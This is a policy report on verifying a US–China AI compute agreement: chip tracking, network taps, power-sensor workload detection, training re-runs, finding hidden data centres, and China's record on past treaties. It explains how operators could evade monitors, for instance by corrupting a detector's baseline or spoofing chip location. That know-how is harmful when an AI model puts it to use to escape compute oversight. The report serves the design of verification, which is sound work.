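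Chips could also help to verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device and make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

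### Satellites and site visits

A state can use national technical means, such as satellites, without the other side's consent. Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment and detect its heat, although small sites are much harder to find. Analysts can use the images to roughly estimate how much computing a site could do, but not to distinguish AI training from a weather simulation.

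Intelligence agencies can learn more by intercepting messages, breaking into networks or recruiting informants. These methods do not require the other state to disclose anything, but it may treat them as hostile. Other governments also have difficulty checking the evidence, because publishing it might expose the source.

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, and install cameras to record anyone moving or altering the equipment. The host government would have to admit foreigners to a strategically important site, but its officials could accompany them throughout, as host officials do in nuclear inspections.

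Inspectors can restrict what a rack of servers computes, even though they cannot see the computation. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text that a deployed model produces, but not the much larger updates that thousands of chips exchange when they train a model together. This method would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It suits a ban on large training runs better than a rule that allows them under conditions.

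### Monitoring network traffic

Inspectors could learn more about what a data centre is doing by attaching devices called network taps to its cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would record hashes of all data passing through the cables between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could later choose some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers would check it against the declared work.

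Both sides would have to trust the device, so the design tries to let each watch the other. The inspectors receive only hashes, and a splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of whatever the inspectors receive, which shows that nothing else has leaked. The device also changes the timing of messages and replaces some of their technical details with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, because an operator could otherwise hide information in the timing or those details.

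The operator would have to send all its traffic through such devices, store the underlying data for as long as the agreement required, and accept physical monitoring of the building so that nobody could carry out a disk. Even then, the taps would not stop a secret training run, though they would make it hard to get the finished model out. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

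Taps between individual chips would show much more of the computation, but Baker and colleagues caution that manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips to make them possible.

### Measuring power use

A sensor on a chip's power supply can record electric current without access to the operator's software. The current follows a different pattern when the chip is training a model than when it is answering users' questions. In 2026, researchers began testing whether they could recognise from this pattern training that an operator tried to hide.

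*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises earlier results from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings of a chip's current during ordinary workloads and 680 during deliberately disguised ones. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for unfamiliar model families. One disguise cut the detection rate to between 48% and 88%, but a second test raised it to at least 98%.

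Kimpson's software learned the pattern of permitted work and flagged anything else, instead of learning what forbidden training looks like. On one Nvidia H200 chip, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods of secret training, across five methods of concealment. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

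But an operator could sabotage the method while inspectors were setting it up. The inspectors have to record permitted work on the operator's own chips, and they set the alarm so that only the most unusual 5% of those recordings would trigger it. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, training starts to look normal. Adding 18 periods of training to 340 periods of permitted work reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The inspectors would get no warning, because the system still detected undisguised training.

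Scale is another difficulty. The continuous test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held for every chip, a data centre with 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving oddly together. Kimpson's test also used a very small model, and he did not test the detector against an operator who adjusted the disguise to evade it.

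To enforce a limit on compute, inspectors must also know how much hidden computing a chip has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on hidden computing from a record of power use, since every operation uses energy.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it uses between saves. Inspectors choose an interval between saves at random, start from the weights saved at its start, train on the recorded data and compare the result with the weights saved at its end.

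Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the recorded work. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand. If one in a hundred were false, about 300 checks would give a 95% chance. The operator must submit hashes of the records before learning which ones the inspectors will choose.

Chips do not always produce the same result when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error that a dishonest developer might exploit. A developer might also be able to invent records of training that never took place, which inspectors would need further tests to detect.

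To protect the model's weights and data during the re-run, Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" that the two states guard together. The inspecting state would supply and run the computers, and the other state would control everything that left the building. Only a little information, such as a verdict on compliance, would come out.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a related method for commercial customers, who could use a secure processor to recompute selected parts of a supplier's fine-tuning or of a model's answer. A government with its own chip engineers is a much stronger opponent than a company that cheats its customers. Recomputation also cannot detect work that a developer does not declare.

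### Building checks into the chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism could make a chip keep its own records. The chip would start only with approved system software, which would sign a certificate for each job listing the code, data and model used. Inspectors would get more detail and need to be on site less than with any other method.

A related feature, confidential computing, would let two governments run an agreed test on a model without seeing each other's secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it in safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

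These checks depend on chips that a hostile government cannot tamper with. According to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware faults after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If a Chinese data centre used American chips, China might fear a hidden off-switch, and the United States might fear that Chinese engineers had altered the chips.

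Engineers could instead put a secure processor next to each chip, inside a case that reacts to tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

Some designs would also enforce the rules by requiring the chip to have a digital licence that expired regularly. If nobody renewed the licence, the chip would slow down or stop. Many governments would refuse to let another country hold that power. Researchers have suggested requiring several governments to approve each decision, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

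### Asking the people who work there

Inspectors could interview an AI developer's employees in confidence, showing them what their employer had declared and asking whether it was true. Training a frontier model usually involves hundreds of people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Employees who had agreed to lie might contradict one another. Regular meetings in person would also make it harder for a government to silence potential whistleblowers.

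Interviews with a state's AI experts need little new technology, so governments could use them soon. The inspected state would have to let its experts speak privately to foreign officials, and the two sides would have to limit the questions to protect other secrets. The results would depend on how many people knew about a breach and how loyal they were to their government, which could hide a breach by giving the work to a small group and watching them closely. Interviews will also become less useful if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

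### One training run through six layers

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods in six layers: features inside chips, network taps, power sensors combined with re-running, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. They designed each layer to detect any kind of large breach on its own, if fully developed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer declares a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 chips over 90 days. If each chip completes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the data centre can perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. The developer secretly uses the remaining third of that capacity to train a second model, with more than twice the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

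The chips' certificates should list the second run. If the developer uses a security flaw to suppress the certificates, the network taps will still record traffic between servers that doesn't fit the declared run. The developer might disguise this traffic too, but the power sensors would then show the chips doing more work than the declaration explains. The developer could reply that its software was inefficient and the declared run needed all that power. Inspectors could test this claim by re-running a few parts of the training and measuring how long they took.

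The second run also needs staff to prepare data and repair faults. Any of them might report it or give an inconsistent answer in an interview, and a foreign intelligence agency might intercept their messages. Every trick that defeats a technical layer means more people know about the run. One expert told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company would normally learn of a change to an existing design.

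The protection that six layers give depends on whether they fail independently. If each had a 30% chance of detecting the second run, independently of the others, they would have a combined chance of 88%. But a small, loyal team might defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the foreign agency's informants all at once. If those three layers worked as one, the combined chance would fall to 76%. The developer could also avoid the taps and sensors by training the second model at a site unknown to inspectors.

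### Which methods are ready?

Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms for readiness and how well they suit different kinds of agreement. He picks six as the core of a treaty with its own inspectorate.

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
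| Secure processor attached to the chip | Needs research and development |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Needs research and development |
| Physical inspection | Ready to use |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Partly ready |

He concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature, which is true of four of the six. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and secret government projects may be further ahead.

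Ansari cites an estimate that the new chip features would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. If work began in April 2026, the features would be in wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks that between about 2032 and 2036, the spread of chipmaking and better methods of distributed training could make it impossible to require such features everywhere. Both sets of dates are rough, and they overlap, so the features could arrive too late.

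Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about monitoring chips that inspectors already know about. Of the eight proposals for international agreements they compared, seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work. They think permanent inspectors, cameras and sensors would be enough to control a known data centre, because inspectors still in doubt could have the power switched off. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a breach shrinks.

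The two assessments differ partly because they cover different rules. Inspectors can use fairly simple methods to confirm that a data centre is switched off. If an agreement lets the data centre keep working but limits what it may train, inspectors need either the immature technology or access so close that governments may refuse it. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not such political objections. A complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a moderate limit, though much harder to negotiate.

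### How far is arms control a model?

The closest precedents for a US–Chinese agreement are the treaties between Washington and Moscow. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, and for 13 years each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It required every missile and bomber to have an identification number and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

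A chip register would resemble New START's numbering system. Inspectors could also count AI chips as they left the factory, as they once counted missiles. But the most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims, so two governments could not arrange inspections there as easily as at their own plants.

The comparison with American and Soviet arms treaties fails on how AI chips are used. Those treaties limited the number of weapons, but the same chip can be legal or illegal depending on the program it runs, and its owner can change the program in seconds.

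The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have experience with materials that have both peaceful and military uses. The IAEA uses seals, cameras and inspections to check a state's nuclear material against its declared accounts. The OPCW inspects commercial chemical plants and sorts chemicals by risk.

Nuclear inspectors have some physical advantages over AI inspectors. Uranium is radioactive, and particles of it can remain in a building long after the material is gone. AI chips are hard to detect at a border, and a deleted training run may leave little evidence unless a sensor or log recorded it. But AI inspectors would have a larger target to look for, since a frontier training run uses thousands of chips for months, while the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

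The IAEA offers a realistic security standard. Its seals reveal tampering, even though they can't always prevent it, and Ansari argues that chips should do the same. A state with an advanced laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but it could hardly do this to thousands without leaving traces. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip.

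The precedents also show how much inspections depend on politics. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, but none has done so. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked material that Iraq had declared, and they missed its secret weapons programme. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

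### Rules that chip monitoring cannot check

Monitoring thousands of chips works poorly for detecting small-scale uses of AI. Fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its original training, according to figures that Ansari cites, so a developer could remove a model's safeguards this way without attracting attention. A small deployment could also go undetected if its power use fell within the sensors' margin of error. Better sensors would not improve the safety tests, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as in its early stages.

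To prove that another government had breached a duty to report serious AI incidents, a state would have to show that an incident had happened and that the other government had known about it and kept silent. Power readings and training records would not establish this. The US government, for example, might not know about an incident itself, because no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The United States and China had discussed a system for notifying each other, but it was not yet operating in mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Domestic reporting laws and whistleblower protection would help more with this problem than a chip register.

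Compute monitoring is also a poor way to check whether humans control weapons. A promise that a person will decide whether to launch a nuclear missile concerns military procedures, and the software involved might run on very few chips. Inspectors could watch a demonstration, but the armed forces could change the software or the orders afterwards. Few governments would let a rival inspect their nuclear command systems for such changes, because the access could show the rival how to disable those systems.

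## Could a secret AI project be detected?

Governments could probably find a secret data centre with 100,000 AI chips, but they could easily miss one with a few hundred. The extent to which secret projects would weaken an agreement therefore depends on how much compute a dangerous project needs, and better algorithms keep reducing that amount.

A state could cheat at data centres that inspectors already visit, where power sensors, network taps and interviews might expose it, or at a site it never declared, where inspectors have installed nothing. Undeclared sites are most dangerous when an agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, a hidden project could use only chips that its government had already put aside. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips at present, because it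 would have to be so large and complex.

### The size of a secret training run

Suppose a government wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It has 10,000 chips, and each completes about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. Together they complete 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

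Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which implies 13 megawatts for this site. The real figure could be 10 to 20 megawatts, depending on the chips and cooling. That is roughly what 10,000 American homes use, and many factories use as much.

The legal limit on training compute determines how large a hidden site must be to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵, and one, by Scher and colleagues, at 10²⁴. A state would need about 100,000 chips to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 290 days, but only 100 to reach 10²⁴ in the same time. A low limit leaves a larger margin of safety if everyone obeys it, but inspectors have to look for much smaller sites.

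### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

The table shows the example run if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use.

| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 10,000 | 13 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 97 days | 3,300 | 4 MW |
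| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 32 days | 1,100 | 1.4 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11 days | 370 | 0.5 MW |

A year from now, a developer could stay just below a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and still build a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. To keep forbidding the same capability, the parties would have to lower the limit every year and search for ever smaller sites. Newer chips add to the problem because they do more computing with the same power.

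Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that the gain was about four times a year. The number of chips needed would fall from 10,000 to 1,000 in almost four years at the slow end of the interval and in about 17 months at the fast end.

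Small projects may also gain less than these averages imply. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and could explain only a small part of the estimated gains. Much of the improvement seemed to appear only at large scale. If that is right, a secret project with a few hundred chips would gain less than the table shows.

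### Can anyone count the chips?

Public records leave many frontier chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of them to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 1.12 million of these are attributed to China and about 3.4 million to other owners. They expect that further work would trace many of these chips and leave around a million unaccounted for. That number roughly limits the size of any hidden cluster, but a million chips would still fill a hundred sites like the one in the example.

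Grunewald and Fist (2025) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how poorly outsiders can count smuggled chips. But the buyers were evading American rules, not Chinese ones, and many of the chips presumably went to ordinary commercial data centres. The Chinese government could choose to declare those chips under an agreement.

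China also makes its own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend chips in 2026. These numbers are small compared with Nvidia's, but inspectors would have to watch Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

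Chips have leaked even from the Taiwanese part of the supply chain. US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million chip dies that Huawei obtained through intermediaries. Huawei's leading chip contains two dies, so this was enough for up to a million chips. The case shows that a company can make chips without knowing who will get them, so counting chips as they leave the factory isn't enough.

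Chinese companies also rent computing abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so that their company could train models on rented servers. American export rules did not generally forbid this. A rented data centre is less secret than a hidden one, because its owner knows that the chips exist and who is paying for them. But if the host country stayed outside the agreement, inspectors might know where the chips were but not be able to find out who was using them.

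*Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the American forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines a US–Chinese deal to slow AI development. A supplement estimates that if China began a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a breach. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives a median of roughly 0.5% and suggests that the United States could probably divert a similar amount.

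Half a per cent of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted is about 100,000, enough to complete the example run in 29 days. The scenario's deal takes place when there are far more chips, and its median for China is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a measure that converts all chips to the speed of an H100. As the world's total grew, inspectors would have to account for a larger share of it to rule out a hidden group of the same size. For a group of 10,000, that share is 99.95% of today's stock, but about 99.997% of the 300 million or so chips that the scenario's estimates imply.

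The United States could hide a given amount of computing power more easily than China could, because it has many more chips. By the UN panel's figures for large supercomputers, 0.5% of the global total is less than 1% of the American share but more than 3% of the Chinese share. Chinese officials would therefore have at least as much reason as American officials to demand a careful count.

### Finding the building

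Satellites are good at detecting large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe software, written by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Large data centres need cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of their size, while small ones can look like any other commercial building. Four sites is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better than one researcher with public images.

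The number of buildings to check also rises quickly as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. These figures include only acknowledged data centres, not ordinary buildings that might contain one.

Searching China's larger data centres looks manageable. *More than meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports 633 large and very large data centres there in 2023. Strider, which sells intelligence from public sources, identified 207 AI data centres owned by Chinese organisations, of which 106 were operating. Inspectors could visit a few hundred sites in a year or two, but they would not know how many they had missed.

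Epoch AI's public search for large sites has found buildings holding only about 15% of the world's frontier chips. It warned that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant amounts of compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. By contrast, Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about *Plan A*, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Both figures could be correct, because a government can declare sites that outsiders have not found, though it could also leave sites out of its declaration.

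Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Besides chips, a large site needs staff, power and many specialised parts, which could help reveal it. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records of those parts and inspecting suspicious buildings. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, likewise expect one method to cover another's weaknesses. In 2026 the US think tank IFP was still recommending that intelligence agencies develop and deploy their own ways to monitor AI compute, which suggests that the existing ones are incomplete.

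Few researchers have estimated how long a data centre could stay hidden. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large sites within days or weeks. But their plan relies partly on each country's own police and intelligence agencies, and a government running a secret project would be unlikely to help others find it.

### How long secret nuclear sites stayed hidden

Secret nuclear programmes offer some evidence on timing.

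| Site or programme | Work began | Exposed | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment in Iraq | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War, helped by a defector |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | An Iranian opposition group announced it |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence identified it |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | The United States, Britain and France announced it |
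| Yongbyon centrifuge hall, North Korea | 2009 | 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors |

The delays range from about a year and a half to nearly a decade. Western agencies knew about Fordow for some time before they announced it, so they found it faster than the public dates suggest. But the record omits sites that are still secret, which makes it look better than it is. Yongbyon is the most worrying case for AI because North Korea built the hall inside a complex that foreign analysts were already watching by satellite.

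Other governments nevertheless learned of Natanz, Al Kibar and Fordow before any of these sites had produced material for a bomb. Nuclear plants take years to build and more time to produce anything useful, so even slow detection often came early enough. A data centre, by contrast, could finish the example run within ten months of being switched on.

Searchers would still have time to find a secret site while it was being built. Suppose, using invented figures, that they have a 5% chance of finding it in any month and that it takes a year to build. They would have about a 67% chance of finding it before a 290-day training run ended. If better algorithms cut the run to 97 days, the chance would fall to 54%. The drop is modest because construction accounts for most of the time in which the site could be found. But better algorithms could also allow a smaller site, which would be quicker to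 build and harder to notice, so the real decline would probably be steeper.

### Open-weight models and scattered sites

A secret project can download an open-weight model and train it further, which takes far less compute than building one from scratch. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore separately bans further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. A site with 100 chips could reach that limit in about 29 days. Searching for large data centres would be almost no use in finding a site this small, so governments would have to rely on informants or on developers not publishing the most capable models.

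Published research helps secret projects in a similar way. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that secret projects could use about 38% of the progress made by legal projects if companies had to publish all their training methods, compared with 7% if governments kept the methods closely guarded. These figures are one person's rough guesses, but negotiators still face an awkward choice, because the openness that lets countries check each other's safety rules also helps anyone who cheats.

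Distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, weakens rules that apply only to large sites. It used to be impractical because the sites had to exchange huge amounts of data. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes Google DeepMind research that made such training 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could combine for a large training run. A rule that exempted data centres with fewer than 10,000 chips would miss such a run.

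But spreading a project out does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and every extra site needs its own staff and supplies. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips first and search for buildings second.

### What would count as adequate verification?

Supporters of an agreement reply that inspectors do not have to find every hidden chip. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from cryptography. Such an adversary can be deterred if cheating is likely to be discovered and discovery would have serious consequences, even if some cheating remains physically possible.

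American arms control officials used a similar test. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, defined effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Under this definition, a treaty could still be useful if a small violation went unnoticed. The IAEA also bases its inspection schedule on how quickly a state could turn diverted nuclear material into a weapon.

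The equivalent for AI is to compare the time a hidden site needs with the chance of finding it. The table uses the 10²⁶ FLOP run and the same threefold yearly gain. The last column is a rough judgement based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

| Hidden chips | Time to train the model today | Time for the same capability in two years | Chance of finding a concealed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | Good, but not certain |
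| 10,000 | 290 days | 32 days | Uncertain |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 11 months | Poor |
| 100 | 79 years | 9 years | Very poor |

If the dangerous capability needed 10²⁶ FLOP, verification might be adequate today. Sites small enough to escape notice would take years to finish the computation, and searchers would have some chance of finding larger ones. In two years, 1,000 chips could do the same computation in less than a year, and the same inspections would probably no longer be adequate. Verification would also have to meet a higher standard if a successful project would give its owner a permanent lead.

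Whether a slow secret project matters also depends on what everyone else is doing. In *Plan A*, monitored companies continue to improve their models while a hidden project falls behind. *Plan A* estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make rapid AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports the team's calculation that a state hiding 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

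If the monitored companies halted completely, even a slow secret project would eventually overtake them. A halt is easier to verify at known data centres, but it makes any site that inspectors have missed more dangerous.

Even the *Plan A* team does not treat this risk as small. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance that a secret project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the parties to act, at around 20%. It also cites an estimate by the author's colleague of about a 50% chance that the deal would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. Both numbers are personal judgements, but comparing them suggests that better detection alone would not make an agreement last.

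Verification could remain adequate for longer if governments restricted research on more efficient training, as Scher and colleagues propose, or located existing chips before negotiations gave anyone a reason to hide them. Neither measure would work indefinitely. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that once university-scale hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, any deal between states would depend on trust, so it treats the agreement as something to use within a decade or two.

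## How has China kept earlier international agreements?

If inspectors cannot rule out small secret projects, each government will judge the other's promises partly by its past conduct. China has changed most of the trade measures it lost disputes over at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It also acted against illegal production of an ozone-destroying gas after foreign scientists detected the emissions. But it rejected outright an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea, and fell far short of a promise to buy more American goods. The United States also has a mixed record, and has abandoned more arms control and climate agreements than China has.

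A few selected cases could make China look either reliable or untrustworthy, so the ones below cover different types of rule: trade law with tribunals, an environmental ban, arms control, a voluntary commitment between two leaders, a ruling on rights at sea and a purchase target.

### Trade rules and WTO rulings

When China joined the WTO in December 2001, it accepted the ordinary rules and some extra ones. Most members may tax their exports, for example, but China promised to abolish nearly all such taxes. It also promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest.

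Other members check these promises by reading Chinese laws and listening to their own exporters, and they can take China to a WTO panel. By October 2021 they had brought 47 complaints, covering 34 separate matters. Of the 27 matters that had completed the process, China settled 15 and changed its measures after a ruling in the other 12. Among the 20 that did not concern anti-dumping or similar duties, the only major failure was over film imports. Chinese state companies apparently resisted giving up control of that business, so China let in more American films instead.

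Some of these changes affected important policies. China had used taxes and quotas to limit exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics, and said it was conserving a limited resource. WTO judges held that the terms on which China had joined barred it from using the environmental exception to defend the taxes. China still removed the taxes and quotas.

China often complied with WTO rulings slowly and narrowly. Every case that went to a ruling, except disputes over anti-dumping and similar duties, took at least three years from first consultations to the change in policy. The WTO does not make the loser pay for harm done in the meantime. A dispute over charges on imported car parts lasted about three and a half years, by which time China's car industry was the second-largest in the world. Chinese duties on American chicken lasted from 2010 to 2018. A ruling also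 covers only the measures challenged in that case. In 2016, a year after China had removed its restrictions on rare earths, the United States and the EU had to challenge similar restrictions on other raw materials, which China then quickly dropped. In 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths, this time on grounds of national security.

Compliance was easier when it suited the government's own plans. Ending subsidies for makers of wind-power equipment, for instance, did little harm to an industry that was already growing. Some of China's good record of compliance therefore reflects reforms it might have made anyway.

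American complaints go well beyond these disputes. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2025) said that China's "state-directed, non-market approach" runs counter to the WTO's norms and principles. That is a weaker charge than breaking a rule. China never clearly promised to become a Western-style market economy, and by 2021 no member had tested the broad clauses that come closest to promising this, including one on letting market forces set prices. Trump administration officials called the WTO incapable of dealing with China, according to a policy analysis published by WITA (2018), a Washington trade association, but by then they had brought only one new complaint against China.

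Secrecy is a more serious problem, because it can hide a breach. WTO staff found China's information on industrial subsidies inadequate, although China claimed to have reported them fully in 2019. In 2020 Chinese officials reportedly gave state-owned importers informal instructions to stop buying Australian coal, so Australia had no published order to challenge. An official could give an AI laboratory the same kind of instruction.

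### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol required China to stop almost all production of CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. The protocol's fund paid China to close its production lines. Scientists can check compliance without entering the country, because monitoring stations elsewhere measure the gas in the air.

In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), reported that global CFC-11 emissions had risen. Emissions in 2014–2016 were over 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%, higher than the 2002–2012 average. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that a later investigation traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

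Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so the emissions alone did not prove that anyone was still making it. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, concluded that factories in the region had produced more CFC-11 after the ban. They estimated that products such as foam there held up to 112,000 tonnes more of it in 2019 than before 2013, and much of that gas will eventually escape.

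Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits a Chinese crackdown that followed the scientific studies and other investigations. But Park and colleagues date the fall in production to 2017–2018, so some of it may have come before the crackdown. They think the emissions did not substantially delay the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because the scientists reported the problem promptly and Chinese industry and officials acted on it.

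Nothing public suggests that China's central government ordered the production, which broke Chinese law. But China had promised to end it, and for several years its inspectors either missed the factories or failed to stop them. There were also too few monitoring stations to trace all the extra gas, and the parties to the protocol have since started to look for ways to monitor more of the world.

### Nuclear and missile promises

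China joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. It must not help other countries acquire them, and must ensure that certain nuclear exports go only to sites under international inspection. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani laboratory that no inspector could visit. After American intelligence agencies discovered the sale, the US government considered sanctions, and in May 1996 China publicly promised not to assist uninspected nuclear sites.

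China later wrote export controls into its own law and told the United States that it would start no new nuclear projects in Iran. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules. It kept building power reactors in Pakistan and said that an older contract covered them, but other members doubted this.

China rapidly expanded its nuclear arsenal to about 600 warheads by 2025, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty's disarmament clause sets no limit on numbers. The United States has several times as many warheads and is modernising its arsenal. The clause is too vague to fairly call one country compliant and the other not.

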